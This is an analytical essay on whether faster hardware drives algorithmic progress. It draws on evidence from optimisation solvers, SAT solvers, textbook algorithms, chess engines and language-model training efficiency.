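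Broader tests of linear programming show a much milder slowdown. An earlier study summarised by Koch and colleagues found that CPLEX became 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001 on average across 677 problems, or 23 per cent faster a year. On models with more than 500,000 constraints, it became over 20 times faster, more than doubling in speed each year. The production-planning model has about 400,000 constraints, so its rate of speedup was probably typical of very large linear programs but not of linear programs in general. For the average problem, the rate fell from 23 to 12 per cent a year, rather than from 104 to 12.

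The MIP record is longer, and studies of it have produced different results. Koch and colleagues cite a study of CPLEX versions from 1997 to 2002, and another study, by Achterberg and Wunderling, continues to 2012. Together they show a sharp slowdown. Andrea Lodi and Bixby both compared the 1991 and 2007 versions, but Lodi found a far smaller gain.

| Solver and study | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
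|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, 758 problems | 1997–2002 | 12-fold | 64% |
| CPLEX, Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002–2012 | 4.7-fold | 17% |
| CPLEX, Lodi | 1991–2007 | 68-fold | 30% |
| CPLEX, Bixby | 1991–2007 | 29,530-fold | 90% |
| Gurobi, Bixby | 2009–2015 | 39-fold | 84% |

The first two rows fit Hanson's prediction well because the yearly gain fell by almost three-quarters at about the time processors slowed. The slowdown also appears on difficult problems. Those that had taken the 1997 version more than 27 hours sped up 528-fold on average in five years, while those that were hard for the 2002 version sped up at most 79-fold in ten years. However, the two studies defined difficulty differently.

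Bixby's two figures show almost no slowdown. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that he had an incentive to show large gains, because he ran the company Gurobi when he designed the benchmark and analysed the results. But the same paper argues that his method was conservative in one respect. A test has to stop a solver that takes too long, and recording the cut-off as its time makes an old, slow solver look faster than it was.

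Lodi's comparison probably has this problem too. The 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of 1,852 problems within the 30,000-second limit, and the 2007 version solved 67 per cent. Nobody knows how long the old version would have needed for most of the problems it failed to solve. These unknown times may explain part of the 435-fold gap between Lodi's total and Bixby's, but the gap is so wide that neither total is strong evidence alone.

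Koch and colleagues tried to avoid the difficulty by averaging only over problems that both old and new solvers could solve. This excludes 149 of the 240 problems in a 2017 benchmark. None of the old solvers could solve any of these 149 within a day, while the new ones solved them in an average of 104 seconds. If each failure were counted as taking the full time limit, the algorithmic gain on this benchmark would be 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Over 20 years, those gains are equivalent to 20 and 34 per cent a year.

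Other choices in the study favour the new solvers. Developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems, and these solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old MIP solvers used one. Some of the 50-fold gain therefore comes from parallel hardware. If eight cores had made every MIP eight times faster, the serial gain would be about sixfold, or 10 per cent a year. The true serial gain must be higher, because few problems speed up that much with extra cores.

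Serial MIP algorithms probably improved more slowly after the early 2000s, judging by the two CPLEX studies that measured progress in similar ways, but how much more slowly is unclear. Koch and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their own data, writing that further speed-ups from hardware had "gone mostly stale" while the solvers were "still going strong".

### Why slowing together would not prove the hypothesis

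Even a clear slowdown in both hardware and algorithms would have other explanations. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea in solver design helps a smaller subset of problems than the last. These diminishing returns would have set in even if processors had kept improving at their old rate, and the two slowdowns would then have coincided by chance. Comparing two periods also gives only one change to explain, and much else in computing changed after 2001.

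Progress on textbook algorithms slowed long before progress on chips did. Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of exact algorithms, each made up of methods that solve the same problem, through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known, but the share fell in later decades, while serial processors were still speeding up quickly. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries had run out, that researchers had turned to approximate methods, or that some algorithms could not be improved further.

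Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, reports a talk in which Jayson Lynch of MIT said that 65 per cent of the algorithms in this survey had reached a proven lower bound on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For these, faster computers could not lead anyone to a method that scales better. Hanson could fairly answer that researchers prove such results on paper, so they belong to Barnett's theoretical source, and that his own hypothesis concerns the practical tinkering behind something like a MIP solver. But the history of textbook algorithms shows that progress on serial algorithms can slow even when hardware does not.

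The prediction also doesn't strictly follow from the hypothesis. Suppose hardware drives algorithms because developers have to test their ideas. A serial solver runs on one core, but its developer can use a thousand cores to test it on a thousand problems at once. In a small-scale example of such parallel testing, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran up to four serial solvers at once on each machine in a cluster while choosing their test problems. Cheaper parallel hardware can therefore speed up the search for serial algorithms. If it does, serial algorithms could keep improving after serial chips slow down, and Hanson's hypothesis could be true even though his prediction failed. The prediction is safest where the obstacle to testing an idea is a single long run on one core.

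### Did better algorithms have to wait for bigger machines?

Hanson later suggested that people knew of better algorithms but could not use them. This idea can be tested more directly, because a new algorithm that needs a modern machine should lose its advantage on an old one.

Fichte and colleagues ran this kind of test for SAT solvers. They ran six solvers, three from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved.

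| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver solved 106 problems on the old machine, slightly more than the 93 that the best old solver solved on the new machine. So two decades of software progress helped at least as much as two decades of hardware progress. Comparing solvers on the 1999 machine alone is more useful for judging Hanson's suggestion. On that machine, even the weakest of the newest solvers beat the strongest of the old ones. The newest solvers would therefore have been an advance in 1999, and the hardware of the time would not have prevented people from using them.

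The older solvers, however, changed rank between machines. On the 1999 machine, siege solved about half as many problems as Grasp, which was seven years older, but on the 2019 machine siege solved more. This is the pattern Hanson described, in which a newer method becomes the better choice only when computers improve. The ranking of the newest solvers also reversed, with Glucose ahead on the old machine and MapleSAT on the new one. Grasp solved only three more problems on the 2019 machine than on the 1999 one, while MapleSAT solved 118 more.

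The test may understate how much new algorithms depend on new hardware. Fichte and colleagues gave the Pentium III 1.5 GB of memory and avoided recent competition problems, some of which were too large to run on it. In linear programming, memory was sometimes the only obstacle. Koch and colleagues describe a model with 29 million variables, released in 2008, that suited only barrier methods, a well-established class of algorithm. These needed about 256 GB of memory. In 2009 someone solved the model in 139 days by using disk storage for the missing memory. A machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory now solves it in 16.5 hours.

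Overhead seems to matter less for textbook algorithms. To check whether methods that scale better also take more steps at the outset, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps for the earliest and latest algorithms in 65 per cent of their algorithm families. They found almost no systematic increase in this overhead. Fast matrix multiplication is a famous exception, since some of its methods have so much overhead that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented them. Sherry and Thompson counted arithmetic steps but not memory, so their result does not rule out cases like the 2008 model.

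### Parallel algorithms

Hanson expected parallel algorithms to keep improving at their old pace because parallel hardware was doing so. The best survey, Tontici's MIT thesis *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (2024), finds that more problems have had parallel improvements than serial ones since the 1980s. This gives Hanson little support, because the lead began about two decades before serial processors slowed. It also reflects the number of problems improved, not the size of the improvements, and most of the parallel algorithms in the thesis do not reduce the complexity of the problem.

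The dates in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same thesis, fit Hanson's account even less well. The paper puts the peak of progress in the 1970s for exact serial algorithms and in the 1980s for parallel algorithms. Multicore processors reached ordinary computers only in the 2000s. If the supply of parallel hardware drove progress in parallel algorithms, that progress should have peaked then or later. Specialised parallel computers did exist in the 1980s, and the prospect of better ones may have been enough to attract theorists, but in that case expectations about hardware were driving the research, not the ability to run more experiments.

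MIP solvers have had difficulty making good use of parallel hardware. They split a problem into smaller ones, called nodes, and discard those that cannot contain the best answer. Most recent algorithmic advances reduce the number of nodes, while extra cores mainly help by processing more nodes at once, so better algorithms leave less work to divide among the cores. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms have become partly "non-synergistic", which they say was not true in the past. A solver using a single core was the fastest on four of the 13 problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour.

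Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of operations at once, have taken even longer to have an effect. They had been widely available for about a decade by 2020, yet Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. GPUs are built for dense tables of numbers, and the tables in these problems are almost all zeros. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) is a linear programming solver written for GPUs, and its developers tested it on an Nvidia H100 against a commercial solver on an ordinary processor. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the growing use of GPUs for linear programs as a reason to think that solvers are still improving.

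This sequence fits the idea that new hardware leads to new algorithms, but with a delay of ten years or more. A delay that long would also make the serial test less conclusive, because solver improvements as late as 2015 could still have depended on the rapid gains in processor speed before 2005.

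## Why larger problems make better algorithms pay off

Hanson suggests that users switch to high-overhead algorithms as their machines grow. In this way, better hardware could lead people to use better algorithms without any new discoveries. Faster machines let people take on larger problems. On a large problem, a method whose computation grows slowly with problem size is faster even if it has a lot of overhead, while on a small problem a cruder method can be faster.

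### Two methods and their crossover

Suppose a simple method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and an elaborate one needs 100 × n × log₂ n. They cost the same when

$$n^2 = 100\,n\log_2 n, \quad \text{or} \quad n = 100\log_2 n,$$

which happens at about n = 996. At n = 100, the simple method is 6.6 times as fast. At n = 1,000,000, the elaborate one is about 500 times as fast.

The table assumes that people always solve the largest problem they can finish in an hour. The gain is the simple method's step count divided by the elaborate method's, so a gain below 1 means the elaborate method is slower.

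| Steps the machine performs in an hour | Largest problem, simple method | Largest problem, elaborate method | Gain on the simple method's largest problem | Gain on the elaborate method's largest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 100 | 22 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1,003 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10⁸ | 10,000 | 63,000 | 7.5 | 39 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 4.5 million | 60 | 2,000 |
| 10¹² | 1 million | 350 million | 500 | 124,000 |

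No new algorithm is invented between the first row and the last. In the last three rows, each hundredfold improvement in hardware still raises the algorithmic gain about eightfold on the simple method's largest problem and 50- to 60-fold on the elaborate method's. On a logarithmic scale, the gain grows about 45 per cent as fast as hardware in the first case and almost 90 per cent as fast in the second. Grace's range was 50 to 100 per cent. The formulas here are invented, so the resemblance is not evidence about her fields, but the example shows that faster hardware can make algorithmic gains of that size appear without any new ideas. This effect could not explain gains on a fixed set of problems, such as those she took from the SAT competitions.

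In *Algorithm Design Techniques*, Bentley (1984) compared a slow algorithm on a supercomputer with a fast algorithm on a home computer. Both found the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n positive and negative numbers. The slow algorithm, in code that Bentley and a colleague had finely tuned for a Cray-1, took 3n³ nanoseconds. The fast one, written in the slow language BASIC on a Radio Shack computer, took 19.5n milliseconds. Its constant was 6.5 million times larger, but its running time grew only in proportion to n. For 1,000 numbers, the Cray needs 3 seconds and the home computer 20. They take the same time at about 2,500 numbers. For a million numbers, the Cray would need 95 years and the home computer 5.4 hours.

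Bentley also lists methods for solving a family of equations on a grid of N × N × N points. These equations are used to simulate oil wells, nuclear reactors and aircraft wings. Gaussian elimination, which he dates to 1945, takes N⁷ operations, and multigrid, from 1978, takes 60N³. Switching to multigrid therefore cuts the number of operations by a factor of N⁴/60, which is about 1,100 for N = 16, 280,000 for N = 64 and 72 million for N = 256.

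The same list contains a less extreme crossover. Cyclic reduction, from 1970, takes 8N³ log₂ N operations, fewer than the newer multigrid method when N is below about 181. On a grid with N = 64, which Bentley calls typical, multigrid needs 25 per cent more operations than cyclic reduction. A machine 28 times as fast could solve a grid with N = 181 in the time the old machine took for N = 64, and multigrid would be the better choice on any larger grid.

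In chip design, better hardware made the problem itself larger. When a chip's layout contained about 1,000 geometric shapes, a program could check it in a few minutes by comparing every pair. Bentley writes that this would take months for layouts with millions of shapes, but methods that need about n log n steps for n shapes finish in a few hours.

### Problem size across textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson also calculated how much the textbook algorithms in their survey had improved. For 110 of the 113 families, they compared the number of steps the first algorithm took with the number later ones took, at three problem sizes. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems. But 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because the number of steps grew exponentially with problem size in an early algorithm but not in a later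 one.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The study measured hardware progress with a standard benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017. An earlier version, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32 per cent a year. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of 1.06 trillion. The earlier version divided the algorithms into 128 families and got almost the same shares, so the result does not depend much on how the algorithms are grouped.

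All three rows describe the same algorithms, discovered in the same years. A quarter of the families go from improving more slowly than hardware to improving faster just because the problem is larger. Nearest-neighbour search, which finds the item in a collection most similar to a given one, improved by a total of 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. These figures come from replacing n steps with log₂ n.

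Crossovers probably matter less here than how the gain grows with problem size. Sherry and Thompson found almost no systematic rise in overhead, so most of the improved textbook algorithms should have been worth using on fairly small problems as soon as they were published. Larger machines then made them more valuable. This growth in value could also make algorithmic progress look smoother than it is. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, while hardware improved steadily. But if people's problems grow with their machines, the benefit of a single old jump increases every year, in step with hardware.

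These are worst-case formulas, which can be a poor guide to performance in practice. The ellipsoid method for linear programming has a much better worst-case guarantee than the standard simplex method, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made it perform satisfactorily in practice despite serious attempts. For working software, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews studies of solvers, games and deep learning, and finds that algorithmic progress was often equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years, though this varied widely between fields and problem sizes.

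### Old and new software on old and new machines

A two-by-two test can show how much of the progress depends on hardware and software improving together. The experimenter runs old and new software on both an old and a new machine. If the two kinds of progress are separate, the new software should be faster than the old by the same factor on both machines. If its advantage is larger on the new machine, some of the progress appears only when both are new, which is called an interaction.

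When there is a crossover between two algorithms, the benefit of switching depends on how fast the hardware is, which is an interaction between hardware and software. In the invented example, switching to the elaborate method makes the slowest machine less useful and a machine a million times faster much more useful. But this interaction isn't evidence about how anyone came up with the new software.

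The SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues is a complete test of this kind. The next table shows what share of the 200 problems the three old and three new solvers solved. The "combined" rows count a problem as solved if at least one of the three solvers solved it.

| Solvers | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old, average | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New, average | 46.8% | 95.5% |
| Old, combined | 43.5% | 62.0% |
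| New, combined | 62.0% | 99.0% |

On the averages, a new machine alone adds about 14 percentage points and new solvers alone add about 20, but the two together add 69. Half of the improvement therefore needed both, compared with a third on the combined scores. On the combined scores, old solvers on the new machine also tie with new solvers on the old one, at 124 problems each. A later article, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, cites this experiment as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates", but a tie and a large interaction don't support that claim.

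The interaction may be smaller than it looks, because the scores count solved problems instead of measuring speed. The benchmark's problems were sampled along a bell curve of difficulty, so many are of middling difficulty. A speed-up not quite large enough to solve these adds few solved problems, and a second speed-up of the same size can then add many. Hardware and software could therefore each have sped up work on every problem by a constant factor and still produced a table like this one. But the new solvers on the new machine solved almost all the problems, which would hide part of any real interaction.

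The changes in ranking are harder to explain away. Besides the six main solvers, Fichte and colleagues ran several by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote them all in the same style and without optimizing them for particular hardware. One used the backtracking search that was standard in the early 1990s. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies a problem before the search begins, reduced the number of problems it solved on the 1999 machine from 6 to 4 but increased the number on the 2019 machine from 4 to 45. This is probably because preprocessing takes time at the start, and only the faster machine had enough of the 900-second limit left to benefit. But another of Knuth's programs did worse with preprocessing on both machines.

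Memory does not explain the differences, because each solver had the same 512 MB on both machines. But some of the interaction may come from chip design rather than from more computation. MapleSAT, which won a major solver contest in 2019, did poorly on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, though they suspected its data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

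### Chess at different levels of play

In chess, playing strength takes the place of problem size. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a two-way test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He wanted to separate software that is better on any machine from software that is better adapted to big machines, and he proposed two matches:

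- Give the old engine the hardware of its day, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- Give the new engine the hardware of its day, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

The first match measures how much the software improved at the job the old engine was built for. The second also includes whatever the new engine gained by being designed for more compute. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine wins the first match with a hundredth of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete in the second. The software gain would then be 100-fold or 10,000-fold, depending on the level of play.

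The answers can differ so much because each doubling of compute adds less strength than the one before. In the discussion below the proposal, a contributor called hippke estimated that doubling compute adds about 300 Elo points for very small amounts of compute, 70 in the usual range and 30 after about ten doublings. Suppose new software adds 300 points. If each rate held across all 300, the old engine would need twice the compute to catch up at the lowest level, about 20 times in the usual range and about 1,000 times at the highest level.

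*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment by hippke, covers part of the proposed test by running a modern chess engine on old hardware. IBM needed the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Stockfish reaches the same level on an ordinary PC from 1994. Hippke estimated that the better software was equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute, or ten years of hardware progress. Neural-network engines lost more of their strength on slow machines.

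The 2021 experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, did the reverse. Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which was too one-sided to measure the gap. Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one, while good desktop processors had become only eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. At the level of the 2021 engine, the software gain was 167 per cent as large as the hardware gain, well above Grace's range.

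The division between hardware and algorithms is less clear in Elo points. Hippke found that eight times the compute closed 189 points of the gap between the two versions. The whole gap was 379 points on a list that rates many engines, so hardware accounts for 50 per cent of the progress on that measure. It accounts for 30 per cent if the gap was 631 points, as Stockfish's developers found by testing versions against each other, but such tests tend to exaggerate differences. The smaller gap fits Hippke's experiment better. Eight times the compute is three doublings, and two more, to 32 times, closed the rest of the gap. Those two doublings would have had to add 190 points if the gap was 379 but 442 if it was 631, although each doubling normally adds less than the one before. All the games were very fast, with 30 seconds or less per game.

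A smaller match supports the same conclusion. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tested two strong players' claim that ten years of progress in chess engines had come entirely from faster computers. He ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, and Shredder may not have used the newer processor efficiently, but the result is enough to reject the players' claim.

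In a 2010 forum discussion, *harware vs software advances*, Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, gave null-move pruning as an example of a technique that can depend on faster machines. The program simulates giving its opponent a free move, and if its position still looks good after a shallower search, it skips the full search of that line. Shortening the search by three extra moves is reasonable in a deep search, but Hyatt thought it too dangerous in the searches of about five moves that were typical in 1990, because almost none of the search would remain. A programmer who knew the technique in 1990 could therefore have been right not to use it in that form.

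Hyatt and another programmer, Don Dailey, disagreed about how much hardware had improved since 1995. Hyatt counted all eight cores of his current machine and got a factor of about 1,000. Dailey compared single cores running the same program and got about 100. In the same discussion, they disagreed about how to assign credit when a programmer rewrites an engine to suit a new processor.

### Adoption and discovery

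Larger problems can explain when people adopt a known algorithm and how much they appear to gain from it, but they do not show that hardware led anyone to discover it. Adoption can come long after discovery. Ralph Gomory devised his cutting planes, extra constraints that help a solver find whole-number solutions, in the 1950s. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* includes a chart of commercial solvers from 1990 to 2019, in which an almost tenfold speed-up in the release that introduced cutting planes is labelled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". A measure based on solver speed would date that progress decades after the idea. The delay does not prove that programmers were waiting for hardware, since they may have underrated the method.

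Some algorithmic discoveries clearly did not depend on better hardware. Finding the best way to arrange a search tree once took exponential time. In 1971, as Sherry and Thompson recount, Knuth reduced the time to order n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to order n log n. For 1,000 items, the second improvement is a gain of about 100,000-fold. Hardware cannot have improved by more than a small fraction of that between the two results.

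The fast method in Bentley's contest between the Cray and the home computer also came from thought alone. Ulf Grenander of Brown University had met the problem while looking for patterns in images. He knew a method that took about n³ steps and found one that took n². Michael Shamos then designed one overnight that took n log n, and he and Bentley tried to prove that nobody could do better. Kadane (2023), in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem*, recalls hearing about the problem at a seminar in the late 1970s. He was a statistician and new to the problem, but he felt that Shamos's method made no use of the requirement that the numbers be consecutive. He proposed reading through the list once while keeping a running total, and starting again whenever the total fell below zero. Bentley writes that Kadane came up with this in less than a minute.

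No computer was involved in the discovery. Hardware affects only how much the idea helps. Cutting the number of steps from n³ to n is a millionfold gain for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillionfold gain for a list of a million. If computers influenced the discovery at all, it was by being too slow, since Bentley reports that Grenander looked for a better method because the first one took far too long to run.

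## Language-model methods whose advantage grows with training compute

Training compute plays much the same role for language models as problem size does for textbook algorithms. Some training methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. A company that uses such methods and trains bigger models each year will appear to become more efficient, even if its methods don't change. Part of the rapid algorithmic progress in AI may therefore come from using a few old inventions at larger scale.

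### The 22,000-fold estimate

Anson Ho and eight colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's publication date, number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), amount of training text and loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

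They began with a scaling law that other researchers had already measured:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho's team assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, in amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year. When they fitted the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling their ten best versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.8 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, although later papers often date the gain from 2012.

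No pair of models in the data shows a gain of that size, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* warns that recent methods might help little or not at all in small training runs. The paper also tests formulas in which the exponents change over time or between types of model, as they would if some methods worked better at scale. These predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred formula, so the data could not show whether progress was equal at every scale or came mainly in large runs. The later estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on benchmark scores, could not settle this either, because too few of the starting models differed widely in training compute.

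### When better methods and more compute go together

The formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that a laboratory chooses how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work.

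If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, an analyst who cannot observe the quality of the methods will credit the data with some of the methods' benefit and underestimate algorithmic progress. If laboratories with better methods use less data, perhaps because they do not need more to lead the market, the analyst will overestimate progress. In one of Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

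Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

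A ninefold correction to the exponential rate can't be right for the whole estimate, because it would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over the same years. The Transformer alone, which was invented in that period, gives a larger gain even in very small experiments. But Whitfill's general point holds for nearly every estimate based on published models. One remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses both the method and the compute.

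### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where a new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the performance of an old method that uses C. The gain is constant for scale-invariant improvements, but mostly grows with C for the scale-dependent improvements they found.

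They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and undid one improvement at a time. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, and it relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. A newer activation function, the operation each unit of the network applies to its inputs, reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and moving a rescaling step earlier in each layer reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Changing how the size of the training steps shrinks over time saved less than 5 per cent.

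The savings from the individual improvements did not multiply when combined. Undoing four improvements together reduced compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, whereas the separate results implied 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part at a time overstates what each part contributed.

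How far the gains fall short depends on whether one uses fitted curves or individual training runs. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual runs give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. For the LSTM comparison, using individual runs makes the shortfall larger, because they give 5.9 rather than 7.9.

Small experiments cannot account for a gain of 22,000-fold. The team did not test better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or a design called mixture of experts. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for these three gives about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

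In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already suggested that some methods need scale. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes and measured the compute-equivalent gain from several changes.

| Change | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
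| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows are changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. They made the smaller model less efficient to train and had little effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues call such methods compute-dependent and the others compute-independent. However, the gain from the compute-independent methods was also smaller in the larger model, and the gain from all three combined fell by almost half.

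These results are weak evidence. Two model sizes that differ by about a factor of two cannot establish a trend, and each run lasted 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model faster to run, and training loss does not measure that. The larger model's gains for both attention methods also look wrong. They are reported as below 1, but both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1. Correcting them would strengthen the upward trend, but the apparent error makes the numbers hard to rely on.

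### Transformers have a steeper curve

The stronger evidence comes from training each design at many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute:

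$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-a}$$

The 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss, so the left-hand side is the loss that better training could still remove. A larger exponent a means this avoidable loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Design | Exponent a | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The big change in slope is between the LSTM and the early Transformer. The early and modern Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the improvements that separate them count as roughly scale-invariant. If the small difference in their slopes is real, though, the modern version's advantage would grow by about a tenth with every tenfold increase in compute.

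A change in how companies divide compute between parameters and data also matters more at scale. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and training tokens, so a company with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this left large models with too little training data, and demonstrated a more even split with their model Chinchilla.

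Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from the Chinchilla scaling law without training any models. They found a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and almost 18-fold at 10^24. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of its time. That agrees with the 3.7-fold figure but isn't independent support for it, because both calculations use the same scaling law.

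The team then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute it assumes for 2023.

| Source of gain since the LSTM | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

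Scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper gave higher totals, above 20,000-fold, partly because it extended the curves to the larger training runs of 2025. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the revised total. The team suggests that better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

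In AI, the similarity between algorithmic and hardware gains that puzzled Hanson depends on the size of the training run. Hardware performance that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. Gundlach and colleagues put the algorithmic gain at perhaps 20-fold for training runs of around 10^16 operations, but at 2023 compute budgets it is about a hundred times the hardware gain.

### Why efficiency seems to rise when only compute does

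Two curves with different slopes are enough to produce steady "algorithmic progress" without any new algorithms. Suppose the avoidable loss is A·C^(−a) with an old method and B·C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. A company trains a model with the new method and compute C. To match it, the old method needs an amount of compute C_old such that

$$A\,C_{\text{old}}^{-a} = B\,C^{-b}, \quad \text{so} \quad C_{\text{old}} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a}.$$

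Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

If the slopes are equal, the exponent b/a − 1 is zero and the gain is constant. For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so the gain grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The next table applies the published curves to these two designs. The LSTM runs reached only about 10^17 operations, so most of the table is extrapolation.

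| Compute C | Gain if the Transformer uses C | Gain if the LSTM uses C |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 91 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 540 | 93 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,600 | 360 |

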